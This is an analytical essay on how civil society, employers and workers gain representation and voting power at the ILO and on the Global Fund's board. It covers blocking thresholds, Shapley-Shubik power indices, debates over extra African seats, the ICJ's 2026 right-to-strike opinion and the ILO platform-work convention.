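In 2002 the Conference adopted a resolution on tripartism and social dialogue, which Louis describes as an attempt to set the terms of relations with civil society. Civil society organisations could go on helping the ILO, but the resolution asked the ILO to consult its voting groups (governments, employers and unions), as appropriate, about which organisations it worked with.

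International NGOs can hold observer status, which gives them documents and easier access to negotiations. Members have sometimes restricted them tightly. During the negotiation of the domestic workers' convention, members called NGO representatives to order for applauding or booing amendments and strictly limited their speaking time. NGO representatives can also take part as advisers to a national delegation. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* already uses advisers to bring in people whom the delegates might not speak for. It says at least one adviser should be a woman when the Conference discusses questions that specially affect women. In 2011 about a dozen delegations, including those of Belgium, Brazil and the United Kingdom, brought representatives of groups that specialised in domestic work. An adviser may speak only if her delegate asks and the Conference's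 president allows it, and she may vote only while standing in for that delegate.

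## How do NGOs and affected communities vote on the Global Fund's board?

NGOs have had votes at the Global Fund since it started work in 2002, unlike at the ILO, where they have none. The Fund collects money from governments, foundations and companies and spends it on programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its latest fundraising round brought in US$12.6 billion, according to its board paper *Governance Effectiveness* (2026). The board sets the Fund's strategy, approves funding proposals and budgets, and chooses the Executive Director, who heads the staff.

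### How people living with the diseases got a vote

According to the Global Fund's *Civil Society* page, the Fund exists because thousands of community and civil society groups campaigned for more money to fight HIV. That may help explain why NGOs could vote on its board from the start, which was rare in an international body. Bernard Rivers, who founded Aidspan, a Nairobi NGO that monitors the Fund, recalls in *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* (2014) that other people admired the arrangement as an innovation. The board was also unusual because it was divided into two groups that both had to agree, with donors in one and recipients and NGOs in the other. Rivers says this was meant to stop rich donor governments from pushing through whatever they wanted.

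In March 2004, NGOs had votes on the Global Fund's board, but people living with the diseases had only a non-voting seat. *Board Decisions Regarding Governance*, by Rivers, counts 18 votes, nine for donors and nine for recipients. NGOs from developed and developing countries held two of the recipients' nine. The member for "communities", the Fund's word for people living with or affected by the three diseases, was a non-voting member, as were the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's AIDS programme and the World Bank. A private foundation, by contrast, could vote on money for treatment.

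More and more board members disliked this, and at the March meeting the board asked a committee to find a way to give the communities delegation a vote. Members informally discussed two ideas. One would have given communities a tenth vote in the recipients' group, balanced by a tenth vote for a new donor. The other would have set up three groups of seven, made up of donor governments, recipient governments and civil society (including companies and foundations), and required four votes from each.

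The board ended up with the first arrangement. The communities delegation gained its vote sometime between that meeting and April 2014, when Rivers described a board with ten votes in each group. The donor group had also grown, from seven public donors to eight.

Dividing the board into three groups would, in theory, have given NGOs and communities more power. With three seats, they would have needed one ally among the other four members of the civil society group to secure or withhold the group's approval. Under the present rules, they need one ally to block a proposal but four to approve one. But their ally in the civil society group would have been a company, a foundation or the holder of one of two seats not yet assigned, and companies and foundations often have more in common with donors.

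### Who holds the 20 votes

The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) give each of the board's 20 members one vote. In the donor group, public donors have eight seats, private foundations have one and companies have one. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany each have a seat to themselves, and other donors share. The Fund now calls the recipients' side the implementer group. Developing countries have seven seats in this group: one for each of the WHO's six regions and a second for Africa. Developed-country NGOs, developing-country NGOs and communities each have one of the group's other three seats.

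*Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism* (Lambin, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) counts five seats for recipient countries, but the Global Fund's bylaws and its *Constituencies* list both give seven.

The board's donor and implementer groups reflect the alliances people expected in 2002 more than the work each member does. Rivers writes that the founders saw foundations and companies as allies of rich countries, and NGOs and communities as allies of poor ones. The Global Fund's *Members* page shows that a member's background may not match the group's label. The developed-country NGOs' member works for the Elizabeth Glaser Pediatric AIDS Foundation and used to be a lawyer and lobbyist specialising in US health policy, yet she votes as an implementer. The private sector's member runs Goodbye Malaria and helped a restaurant group become one of the first African corporations to give to the Fund,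 and he votes with the donors.

People from outside government also hold some of the developing countries' seats. A minister from Nigeria and a deputy minister from South Africa hold the two African seats, and a senior official from the Maldives holds South East Asia's. But the member for Eastern Europe and Central Asia works for Management Sciences for Health, a non-profit organisation, the member for Latin America and the Caribbean is an independent consultant, and the member for the Western Pacific manages a health programme at a theatre. The bylaws call for "representatives from developing countries" but do not require them to be officials. Civil society members looking for an ally in the implementer group may therefore find someone who has spent a career in NGOs, though that person still has to speak for a region's countries.

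### How the three delegations choose their members

Unlike the ILO's rules for its Conference, the Fund's bylaws let each constituency choose its own board member, subject to any minimum standards the board sets. No government has to approve the communities' member, so a government that dislikes an activist has no formal way to keep her off the board. But someone still has to decide who belongs to the constituency and who chooses its member.

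A delegation supports the board member who represents affected communities. EECA Platform's *Call for membership to the Communities Delegation* describes a group of up to forty people from around the world who are living with HIV or affected by tuberculosis or malaria, and who apply to join. In its 2024 call, the Communities Delegation promises strong consideration for women, young people and "key populations", the public health term for groups at high risk of HIV. An earlier call, which the EECA Platform also carried, especially encouraged sex workers, people who use drugs and transgender people to apply. It also specified that the delegation's leaders, the board member and her alternate, keep the final say over decisions. The alternate can take the board member's place at meetings.

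The Communities Delegation's entry rules are stricter for HIV and tuberculosis than for malaria. Under the criteria in the Irish Global Health Network's *Want to become a member of the Communities Delegation?*, an applicant must be living with HIV, have or have had tuberculosis, or live in or work with communities affected by malaria. A health worker who has never had malaria can therefore qualify. This is reasonable because people catch malaria and recover from it, often several times, but it means that "communities" includes some people who help patients as well as patients.

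Language and institutional support limit who can join the delegation. It works in English because the Fund does. Members join as individuals, but the criteria describe support from an institution as critical to the work. The bylaws are stricter about the board seat itself, reserving it for "one representative of an NGO" who is living with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. A woman who sells vegetables in Lusaka and takes HIV medicine every day has the experience the seat is meant to represent, but to hold it she would also have to represent an NGO, know English well and have enough free time to read board papers.

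New members can rise quickly. The Communities Delegation's *Announcing Our New Members* (2024) introduced Priscilla Ama Addo as a new member that October. By November 2026 she was the board alternate to Anil StClair Padavatan, who works on transgender health in South Africa. The same announcement commits the delegation to being accountable to the people it represents, but the delegation's calls for members describe applications to a committee of peers, not an election among people living with the diseases.

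The developing-country NGOs recruit in a similar way. The Global Fund Advocates Network's *Call for Membership to the Developing Country NGO Delegation* invites nominations of people who represent and work with NGOs in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. After School Africa's *Join Global Fund Developing Country NGO (DCNGO) Delegation 2024 for Young Leaders*, a repost of a later call, describes a three-year term, renewable once, with a yearly performance evaluation. The delegation was then looking for people from regions where it had gaps.

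The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *How We Work* describes how the delegation expects each member to consult the networks for their disease or issue before decisions and report back afterwards. Delegates debate priorities at an annual retreat and revise them during the year. Ten days after the July 2026 board meeting, the delegation published *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026), a report for groups that had not attended, which sets out the delegation's position on each agenda item. An NGO in Malawi can therefore check what delegates argued on its behalf, a check many citizens cannot make on their own health ministry.

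The developed-country NGOs also choose their own member under the bylaws. Their alternate, Katy Kydd Wright, has belonged to the delegation since 2015 and directs the Global Fund Advocates Network, which campaigns for governments to give the Fund more money. Long service gives a delegation expertise but leaves fewer places for newcomers. Rivers argued in 2014 that people who had attended ten board meetings should stay away for three years so that others could learn the work.

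Delegations need money for travel, meetings and staff. *Governance Effectiveness* lists "constituency funding" among the things that suffer when the Fund's operating budget shrinks, so at least some of the money seems to come from the Fund. Members' employers also contribute by giving them time for the work. Relying on the Fund makes a delegation dependent on an organisation it is supposed to oversee, while a delegation that relies on employers will tend to recruit from NGOs large enough to spare someone.

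NGOs have a further conflict of interest because they receive some of the Fund's grants. The developing-country NGOs listed "Funding for civil society" first among their four priorities for 2024–25. Their delegation also wants money to reach people whom governments do not pay for, and small local groups may well reach them better than a ministry does, so the two aims are hard to separate. Recipient governments have the same conflict, since they also vote on the rules for grants that their ministries hope to receive.

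### How many votes a proposal needs

The bylaws require the board to use its best efforts to reach consensus. If those efforts fail, any voting member may call a vote, and the proposal then needs support from two thirds of the members present in each group, implementers and donors. When all ten members of a group are present, seven must agree, so four can block the proposal.

Suppose the board votes on a proposal to stop paying for needle exchanges in countries where drug use is a crime. All ten donors support it, and so do six of the seven developing-country seats. The three civil society seats and the seventh developing-country seat vote against. The proposal gets 16 of the 20 votes but fails because only six of the ten implementers support it. The three civil society seats, with 15% of the board's votes, needed only one other implementer to block it.

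The civil society members need many more allies to pass a proposal than to block one. Passing it takes at least seven implementer votes and seven donor votes, so they must win over at least four of the seven developing-country members and at least seven donors. A small group with these voting rights can therefore protect a programme it values much more easily than it can start one.

The communities' vote made it easier for the civil society seats to block a proposal. If the two-thirds rule already applied to the groups of nine in 2004, a proposal needed six votes from the recipient group, and four votes could block it. The two NGO seats therefore needed support from two of the seven governments to block a proposal, but only one once the communities could vote.

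The Shapley-Shubik index gives a similar picture. It measures a voter's power as the share of possible joining orders in which that voter is pivotal, meaning that its votes bring the total up to the number needed to win. If the three civil society seats in the implementer group vote as one bloc and the seven developing-country seats vote separately, the bloc can take any of eight places in the order. It is pivotal when four, five or six of the others have joined before it, because its three votes then bring the total to seven or more. The bloc therefore has 3/8 of the power, or 37.5%, with 30% of the group's votes, and each developing-country seat has about 9%. On the same assumptions, the old pair of NGO seats had 25% of the power in the group of nine.

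Across the whole board, where a proposal also needs seven donor votes, the civil society bloc has 15% of the votes and a power index of about 21%. The 21% figure assumes that donors vote separately and that the three civil society delegations vote together, which the bylaws don't require. If the three delegations vote separately, each has 10% of the power within the implementer group, the same as its share of that group's votes.

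The rule counts only members who are present, so absences can make it easier for the civil society seats to block a proposal. If two of the seven developing-country members are missing, eight implementers remain and six of them must agree, so the three civil society members can block the proposal without an ally. A member who attends but abstains makes a proposal harder to pass, just as a vote against it would. The board can meet with as few as six members of each group. Alternates make absences less likely, but a delegation that attends reliably has a small advantage over one whose ministers are often busy at home.

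The board can also act without a vote, by sending members a proposal that passes unless enough of them object. Four objections from either group normally stop it, but a proposal *not* to fund something passes unless four members of each group object. The civil society seats and one ally can therefore stop a grant, but they would need four donors to object as well to stop the board from refusing one. This procedure probably matters a good deal for grants, because Rivers reported an unwritten rule in 2014 against discussing particular grants at meetings.

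Rivers found that delegations had sometimes threatened to organise a blocking minority if they did not get their way, which irritated others. He thought that donors now accepted the need to share power, so the double rule was no longer necessary. Lambin and colleagues object that voting in two groups lets donors effectively veto the positions of recipient countries. Implementers have the same formal veto, but donors can also give less money in the next fundraising round if they dislike the board's decisions. An implementer who blocks a proposal may be blocking money that its own people need.

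### The Chair and Vice-Chair

The Chair and Vice-Chair have no votes. The two posts alternate between the donor and implementer groups every three years. The Chair and Vice-Chair run the meetings, and between meetings they can act for the board on urgent matters, with the Chair deciding if they disagree. An implementer who becomes Vice-Chair may therefore have more influence over an emergency than a voting member does.

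In October 2026 Javier Hourcade Bellocq became Vice-Chair of the board, alongside Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, as Chair. According to his official biography, he has been involved with the Fund for more than two decades, in both the Communities and the Latin America and Caribbean constituencies. He does not represent the Communities delegation as Vice-Chair, because the bylaws require the Chair and Vice-Chair to act in their personal capacities. The Global Fund hired a recruitment firm to help with the search (Global Fund, 2025).

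Someone from an NGO first held the post in 2004, when the board chose Hélène Rossert, the developed-country NGOs' member and the head of France's largest AIDS organisation. India's health minister, Sushma Swaraj, was also a candidate, and most people expected her to get more votes, partly because some governments felt it was India's turn. Swaraj withdrew just before the vote and asked the board to unite behind one candidate. The board then elected Rossert unanimously, but for only a year.

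### Africa's two seats

The two constituencies for sub-Saharan Africa received 71% of the Fund's allocations in 2023 but have 10% of the board's votes. *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board* (Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues, *BMJ Global Health*, 2025) argues that this share is far too small and that African governments should have at least one more seat. Dividing the seven developing-country seats in proportion to allocations would give sub-Saharan Africa five of them instead of two.

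The size of the gap depends on the disease. According to Nalugala and colleagues, the two constituencies account for 95% of malaria deaths worldwide and 60% of HIV deaths, but only 33% of tuberculosis deaths. If the seven seats were divided by tuberculosis deaths alone, Africa would get a little over two, about what it has now, and other regions would have a reasonable claim to keep theirs.

Supporters also argue that two people cannot represent so many countries. The African Constituency Bureau's *The African Constituencies are requesting two additional voting seats* lists 22 countries in the eastern and southern constituency and 24 in the western and central one. The bureau is an NGO that provides staff support to both. The paper compares South Africa, which wants to make more of its own medicines, with South Sudan, which has hardly any pharmaceutical industry and is still trying to persuade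 the Fund to let its ministry handle grants. One member has to represent both countries when the board discusses how the Fund buys drugs. Nalugala and colleagues add that programmes tend to work better when governments feel they own them, and that only 57% of the money allocated between 2023 and 2025 passes through African public financial systems. More seats would give the governments more say over the rules behind that figure, though they would not change it by themselves.

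African governments have raised this at least twice. In 2014, the board quickly dropped it and asked for a better case. A second debate ran from October 2023 to July 2024, outside the board's formal meetings, and nobody put the proposal on the agenda. Many members did not want a reform so close to a fundraising round. Nalugala and colleagues report that donors and civil society also raised concerns about the board's "balance" and suggested that the African constituencies do more with the seats they had.

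Opponents of new seats have some good arguments. A larger African team with better staff might achieve more than a third vote. Rivers found in 2014 that members from developing-country governments were more likely than others to arrive poorly prepared, mostly because they had few support staff. An extra member with no staff would have the same trouble. Some critics also say Africans are better heard through the communities and civil society seats. Africans do hold places there. The communities' member works in South Africa, and the alternate for developing-country NGOs runs an organisation in Nigeria.

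The African Constituency Bureau replies that civil society organisations cannot represent whole countries, because governments make the laws, run the health systems and will have to pay when the Fund leaves. This argument is strong on questions such as drug regulation or national budgets, but less persuasive on programmes for people whom a government would rather not serve. Nalugala and colleagues also point out that the Fund could both strengthen the bureau and add a seat. They suspect that donors object because they want to keep control of the money, and international NGOs because they want to keep receiving it. Both accounts come from people who favour more African seats, so the objectors might well describe their motives differently.

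How much civil society would lose depends on how many seats the board adds. The table applies if the two-thirds rule stays, the new seats go to the implementer group, and everyone attends.

| Implementer group | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Allies the civil society seats need to block | Allies the African seats need to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seats, two African (now) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
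| Eleven seats, three African | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve seats, four African | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

With one more African seat, the civil society seats would still need only one ally to block a decision. If they vote together, their index within the group would fall from 37.5% to 33%. With two more African seats, they would need a second ally, and their index would fall to 30%. The first new seat would give the African seats nearly all of the blocking power they would gain from two. The objection about balance is therefore weak against a request for one seat, at least for civil society's own votes, and stronger against a request for two.

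Donors may instead have wanted to keep the number of votes equal between the two groups. They could do that by adding a donor seat, as they did when communities got a vote. The extra seat would not change any number in the table, because each group votes separately, but it would enlarge an already large board.

### The 2026 governance review

The Fund has put off any decision on board seats. The Global Fund's *Governance Performance Assessment*, an outside review from 2024, found the board large but about the right size for its purpose. In early 2025 the board's ethics and governance committee agreed to look again at representation after the next fundraising round. *Governance Effectiveness*, which the board discussed in Geneva in July 2026, defers the question of who sits on the board to the work on the post-2028 strategy. The paper sought members' views but no decision.

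According to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's report, several implementing countries argued at that meeting that reform should strengthen their representation, and some wanted a broader review of the board's membership. In its own statement, the delegation supported "meaningful constituency representation and voice" but took no position on African seats. It also asked members to examine their own habits as well as other people's.

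A smaller change may come sooner and could affect the civil society seats as much. The July paper suggests saving money by having constituencies send fewer people to meetings in person and letting the rest join online. When Rivers was writing, each delegation could bring up to ten people. He counted as many as 150 people in the room, which made candid discussion difficult, and he wanted to halve the size of delegations. A cut would affect some delegations more than others. A donor government with a mission in Geneva can send an expert across town, while a communities delegate may need a visa, a flight and funding for both. The July paper acknowledges that cuts could affect inclusion, particularly for implementer constituencies that cover many countries, and warns more generally against diluting the implementers' voice.

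At a retreat in February 2026, board members discussed whether the Fund might need to reconsider the division between donors and implementers. Rivers had questioned it in 2014, when countries such as China and India were starting to give money as well as receive it. He proposed replacing the double rule with a two-thirds majority of the whole board, so that 14 of 20 votes would pass a proposal and seven would block it. The eight public donors could still block a proposal on their own, and so could the seven developing countries. The three civil society seats would need four allies to block one, instead of one ally, and their voting power index, if they voted together, would fall from about 21% to 17%.

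## Do non-state seats change decisions?

Three civil society members of the Global Fund's board can block a proposal with one ally. On the ILO's Governing Body, employers and workers can pass a proposal if they agree and one government joins them. These voting rules don't prove that a board with non-state members makes different decisions from a board of governments alone.

A non-state group could change a decision by helping to pass a measure, blocking one, or changing its content before anyone votes. A group's votes helped to pass a measure if it would have failed without them, which one can often check by subtracting them from the count. Blocking is harder to see because sponsors tend to withdraw proposals they expect to lose, so the evidence may be work that stopped or a proposal that never reached a vote. To show that a group shaped a measure, one would want the drafts from before and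 after it intervened, and some reason to think that nobody else would have made the change. Such evidence is rare, because campaigners like to claim credit and often ask for things that some governments wanted anyway.

### The employers' refusal to discuss strikes

The clearest case of blocking comes from the ILO's employers and concerns Convention No. 87, a 1948 treaty that protects the freedom of workers and employers to form organisations and run them as they choose. The treaty doesn't mention strikes. Article 3 gives these organisations the right to organise their "activities", and employers and workers have disagreed for more than thirty years over whether that includes strikes.

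Two ILO committees regularly check whether states keep to the conventions they have ratified. The Committee of Experts, whose 20 members serve as individuals, reads governments' reports and points out where a country falls short. The Conference's Committee on the Application of Standards, made up of governments, employers and workers, then picks some of these cases to discuss. *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, recounts a dispute over the experts' reading of that convention. The experts suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention, and by 1992 they had concluded that Article 3 covers strikes. From 1989, employers on the standards committee disputed both this reading and the experts' authority to interpret the treaty.

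In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case involving Convention No. 87 or the right to strike. They and the workers could not agree on a list of cases, so the standards committee examined no cases at all that year. Since then the committee has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on cases under the convention.

Employers hold a quarter of the votes at a full Conference, but they didn't need to win a vote here, because the committee couldn't start without a list and they could block the list. An AI advisor's board might face the same problem if its members had to agree on which complaints of misuse to hear, since a group that disliked one kind of complaint could hold up all the others.

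The employers kept one committee quiet about strikes, but they did not change the experts' view. In 2013 they asked for the experts' reports to state that the experts' views were not legally binding. The 2014 report did so, but it also said that the experts had to determine what the conventions meant, and the Governing Body welcomed this statement by consensus. Courts outside the ILO seem to have kept relying on the experts' view. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, sees no sign that the European Court of Human Rights lost confidence in the ILO's committees on strike cases.

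### How the workers took the dispute to court

The ILO's constitution refers disputes about the meaning of conventions to the ICJ. In 2013 the employers themselves cited this rule to argue that the experts had no authority to interpret treaties. But for years there was no clear majority for a referral, and a joint declaration in 2015 left the question open, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). Early in 2023 the Governing Body postponed a discussion of the dispute. The IOE, the international employers' organisation, says employers and many governments had requested that discussion.

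That July the workers' leader on the Governing Body formally asked for an urgent referral. The employers' leader objected that the request did not follow the usual procedure for setting the agenda. In its written comments on the dispute, the union confederation ITUC (2023) called the objection an attempt to block the discussion that had no legal basis.

The workers could get round the objection by requesting a special meeting. According to the ILO's *Introductory Note* (2023), the chair must call one if 16 members of the Governing Body, or 12 members of the workers' group, request it in writing. All 14 regular worker members signed a request in August. The 14 employer members then used the same part of the rules to get their own special meeting, on a plan to negotiate a new standard on the right to strike at the 2024 Conference. Each group could therefore force the Governing Body to discuss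 a subject without any government's consent. This power may be worth a good deal to a group that governments would prefer to ignore, even though it does not show up in a count of votes.

On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted for the referral by 33 to 21, with two abstentions. If all 14 workers voted in favour and all 14 employers against, as their public positions suggest, then 19 governments supported the referral, seven opposed it and two abstained. On those figures, the governments would have approved the referral to court on their own. The workers' votes still mattered because they cancelled out the employers' votes, which would otherwise have defeated the referral by 21 to 19.

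The employers had held up supervision for a decade, but they could not stop the referral. The next day the Governing Body declined to put their alternative, a new standard, on the 2024 agenda.

The workers didn't get everything they had asked for either. Their July letter included a second question, whether the experts were competent to find a right to strike in the convention and to specify its limits. The draft resolution included this question, but the version put to the vote did not. The ICJ calls the omission intentional without saying who wanted it. It looks like the result of bargaining, and it removed the issue that had annoyed the employers as much as the right itself had. Yet IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* described the vote as asking the court whether the experts' guidance could be the only legitimate guidance on strikes, which is close to the question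 the Governing Body had dropped.

### Six organisations before the court

The Governing Body also asked the court to hear from organisations of employers and workers. The court agreed because of the ILO's tripartite structure, and invited six organisations to contribute. The ICJ's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023) names three union bodies (the ITUC, the World Federation of Trade Unions and the Organization of African Trade Union Unity), two employers' bodies (the IOE and Business Africa) and the International Cooperative Alliance. All six had general consultative status at the ILO, which the Governing Body grants and which carries no vote. Cooperatives, which have no voting group of their own at the ILO, got a hearing this way.

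Five of the six sent written statements, and four spoke at the hearings in October 2025. The union confederation and the IOE spoke directly after the ILO's lawyer and before any state. Wolters Kluwer counts 21 states that thought the convention protected the right to strike and six that did not; Indonesia asked for more talks within the ILO first. The 21 include the United States, which had withdrawn its submissions the month before the hearings.

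The tripartite structure let these organisations appear before the court but didn't give them a veto over the proceedings. One participant argued that the court should decline to answer, because answering would settle a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. Others wanted the court to give special weight to the convention's drafting history, since it recorded what governments, employers and workers had said to each other. The judges rejected both arguments and applied the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties.

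On 21 May 2026 the court found, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that a strike is something workers' organisations do to defend their members' interests, so it can fall within the ordinary meaning of "activities", and that nothing in the convention excludes it. The court found support in two UN human rights treaties that most of the convention's parties have also joined. It considered the drafting history inconclusive, and gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, including the experts whose authority the employers had disputed.

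The judges also considered whether the parties' later practice showed that they agreed on the convention's meaning. A large majority had accepted that it protected strikes, but enough states objected to rule out a finding of agreement. Because the parties are states, a government's objection could help prevent that finding, but an employers' organisation's could not. Non-state groups may vote on a treaty's adoption and still have little formal influence over how it is later interpreted.

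Two of the four dissenters thought the majority had gone well beyond the treaty. According to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, Judge Tomka said the treaty protected the formation and internal running of organisations, not particular forms of economic action. Judge Xue called the ruling human rights advocacy.

Unions were delighted with the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruling. The president of the Canadian Labour Congress, Canada's main union federation, called it "a victory for workers everywhere" in *Canada's unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026). In *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (2026), Novitz and Hendy were surprised only that the judges weren't unanimous.

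The court did not determine the content or scope of the right to strike, or the conditions for using it, so employers can still argue about these. They have long wanted national law and practice to settle such matters, according to Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike* (2026). The opinion leaves room for that and is not binding. Wolters Kluwer expects the opinion to help judges interpret the convention but doubts that it will change much in Belgium. Wolters Kluwer also cites a union index that lists restrictions or bans on strikes in 131 countries in 2025. The ILO said that its Governing Body would probably consider the follow-up in November 2026.

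The dispute is good evidence that a non-state group can block part of an institution's work for years, but weaker evidence that blocking benefits the group. Bogg finds it ironic that the employers' "strike" of 2012 led the court to recognize the right to strike. If the employers had accepted an untidy compromise in the standards committee, the workers would have had less reason to go to court, and the employers could have kept saying that no court had settled the matter.

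### Platform work and domestic work

In June 2026 the ILO's Conference adopted Convention No. 193, on platform work, by 406 votes to 8. Non-state votes did not decide the final result. A full Conference has 374 employer and worker delegates, so even if all of them voted in favour, at least 32 of the 406 votes came from governments. At most eight government votes went against. Governments voting alone would therefore have adopted the convention with at least 80% of the votes for and against, and probably a lot more.

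Any influence must have come earlier, when the Governing Body chose the subject in 2023 or when delegates negotiated the text at the Conferences of 2025 and 2026. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' representatives and a few governments wanted more flexible rules, while workers' representatives and most governments wanted stronger protection. The convention entitles platform workers with an employment relationship to at least the applicable minimum wage, but governments need only consider extending it to other platform workers. This difference suggests the employers may have had some influence, though governments that treat drivers as self-employed had their own reasons to prefer it.

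NGOs had no votes on the convention, but some took part in the work behind it. Human Rights Watch gave input throughout the drafting. The Ford Foundation, a grant-maker, says it took unions, workers' associations and other groups over a decade of advocacy to get the subject onto the agenda, against explicit objections from technology companies and employers. It names the Solidarity Center and a network of labour lawyers among the organisations that helped drivers, domestic workers and data labellers prepare to negotiate. The transport workers' federation, ITF, says in *Historic victory for platform workers* that it, its affiliates and the wider labour movement campaigned for more than eight years.

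ILO Convention No. 193 includes some of what these groups asked for. WIEGO, a network that supports informal workers, argued that platform work is often informal work with a digital interface, and the convention covers the informal economy. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), an EU agency's record of the treaty, notes that it applies to platform workers whatever their employment status. The International Domestic Workers Federation wanted a human involved in automated decisions. Under the convention, workers have a right to a written explanation and a review, with appropriate human involvement, when a significant automated decision harms them.

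The Ford Foundation credits the domestic workers' presence in 2025 with ensuring that the draft kept a human in the loop. It may be right, but it wrote this before the final vote, in an article urging other foundations to fund such work. Human Rights Watch reports that most governments also wanted strong protections, so they might have written something similar anyway. It would help to know who first proposed the wording and who opposed it.

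Many groups also wanted a legal presumption that a platform worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, but this demand is harder to trace in the result. Human Rights Watch describes a requirement that governments take measures to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they work and are paid, and does not mention a presumption. The Conference also ran out of time to finish the recommendation meant to give detailed guidance. NGOs can lobby for its completion, but unlike the workers' group, they cannot force a special meeting of the Governing Body to discuss it.

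The evidence is weaker for the Domestic Workers Convention of 2011. NGOs had access to the negotiations only as advisers to some national delegations and as closely restricted observers. This access may well have improved the text, but no particular clause can be traced to it. The Ford Foundation credits the convention with inspiring an Indonesian law on domestic workers in April 2026, although Indonesia hasn't ratified the convention. The campaign for that law took 22 years, so it began well before the convention existed.

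Groups without votes often rely on groups that have them. The domestic workers' federation joined the Council of Global Unions in 2025, which brought it closer to the organisations that supply the ILO's worker delegates. But formal unions may dilute informal workers' demands when speaking for them, as the Ford Foundation acknowledges. Louis argues that representation in the ILO is necessary for influence but not sufficient, and that long service, money and loyalty to tripartism also matter. "Necessary" is perhaps too strong, because NGOs can lobby friendly delegations, but they still need someone with a vote to take up their case.

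### Civil society's record at the Global Fund

At the Global Fund, NGOs and communities have their own votes, so they depend less on others' goodwill. Interviewees for *Civil Society Inclusion in a New Financial Intermediary Fund*, a comparison by the American health policy organisation KFF, said a key reason for civil society's unusual influence at the Fund was that it could block a proposal with the support of one ally. Many of them had served as civil society board members, so they knew the boards from experience but also had an interest in believing that their work made a difference.

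Lambin and colleagues, who combined a scoping review of the literature with 15 interviews, concluded that funders still hold more power. The two findings are compatible, because a delegation may stop a bad policy and still have no say in how much money a donor pledges. Neither study counts how many proposals civil society blocked or changed, and 15 interviews could not settle that question. Individual decisions are a better test, though three of them show how hard it is to credit anyone with the outcome.

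The decision to give the communities delegation its own vote, which KFF dates to 2004, is the best candidate for one that civil society helped bring about. The NGOs had only two of the board's votes, so they needed donors and recipient governments to agree. This small group gained a lasting increase in power through persuasion and probably a trade with donors, who also gained a seat.

Civil society groups have influenced policy on community-led monitoring, in which local groups collect their own data on whether clinics provide good services and whether patients can get them. According to KFF, civil society groups successfully pressed both the Global Fund and PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme, to adopt and support it, and PEPFAR now requires it. PEPFAR has no international board with NGO seats, because the State Department runs it and Congress oversees it. Because campaigners won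 the same policy from both, their votes at the Global Fund may not have been decisive.

PEPFAR also shows how much consultation can achieve without a vote. Its guidance for 2014 told country teams to record what civil society groups had said and how the teams had considered it. KFF cites an analysis that found nearly 500 civil society recommendations, in full or in part, in the country plans for 2020–21. That count leaves out the recommendations the teams rejected, and most of the 500 may have been small requests that officials would have accepted anyway. Still, officials probably find it harder to ignore a proposal when they have to record a reason, even if the groups proposing it have no vote.

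Civil society may also have helped to stop the proposal for extra African seats, since its members, like the donors, raised concerns about the board's balance. But the donors could have blocked the proposal alone, so nobody can tell whether civil society's objections changed the outcome, though they may have made the donors' position easier to defend.

In these decisions, three civil society seats and one ally never visibly defeated a measure that everyone else wanted. The power to block may still be useful. Rivers found that delegations had threatened to organise a blocking minority, and a successful threat usually ends in a revised proposal that passes without a vote. Minutes that record only the final decision would not show the threat.

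### Voting and non-voting seats in global health

If votes matter, institutions that give civil society a vote should treat it differently from those that only let it speak. KFF compared 14 health and related institutions as they stood in 2022. Six reserved seats for civil society on their main boards, and five of those gave it a vote. The table shows the range of arrangements. Gavi is an alliance that pays for vaccines, UNAIDS is the UN's AIDS programme, and the Global Financing Facility is a World Bank fund for the health of women, children and adolescents.

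| Institution | Civil society's place in 2022 | Vote on the main board? |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 15% of voting seats | Yes |
| Gavi | 3.5% of voting seats | Yes |
| UNAIDS | Five NGO representatives, with 13% of all seats | No |
| Global Financing Facility | Two civil society seats and one youth seat on an advisory group | No |
| World Health Organization | Over 200 non-state groups may attend its assembly and speak, within limits | No |

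Comparing Gavi and UNAIDS suggests that votes alone are a poor measure of influence. One vote among about 28 will rarely decide anything at Gavi, while five people at UNAIDS can divide up the papers, speak on several subjects and talk to more governments. The UNAIDS delegation's terms of reference describe its members as having no formal part in decisions but participating fully in practice. A delegation is likely to overstate its own importance, but the claim isn't unreasonable, because the NGOs also help plan the board's meetings.

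The Global Financing Facility's advisory group meets before the committee that controls the money, so its findings can reach the committee in time to be useful. One of KFF's informants, who knew the Facility well, thought this timing gave civil society some influence without a seat on the committee. The World Health Organization's assembly offers non-state groups much less influence. Their speakers get a few minutes on agenda items they had no part in drafting, and member states have often negotiated the decision beforehand.

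KFF's informants thought that informal participation rarely had as much effect as a fixed place on the governing board. This supports having a seat, but it doesn't show how much the vote itself matters. A seat also brings access to documents, regular contact with governments and a place on committees, where boards do much of their work. All six institutions with civil society seats also require civil society members on formal committees. A group that could join the committee drafting a policy might sensibly prefer that to a vote on the finished text.

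Board members also need time and staff to use whatever status they have. Civil society members often work unpaid and have no one to summarise hundreds of pages for them, whereas a ministry official does the work as part of her job. Turnover is frequent, so some leave just as they have learned the procedures. UNAIDS pays for an office that helps its NGO delegation communicate and consult, so its non-voting members may be better prepared than a voting member elsewhere who reads the papers after work. KFF's informants singled out the Global Fund's delegations as having matured enough to use their position well.

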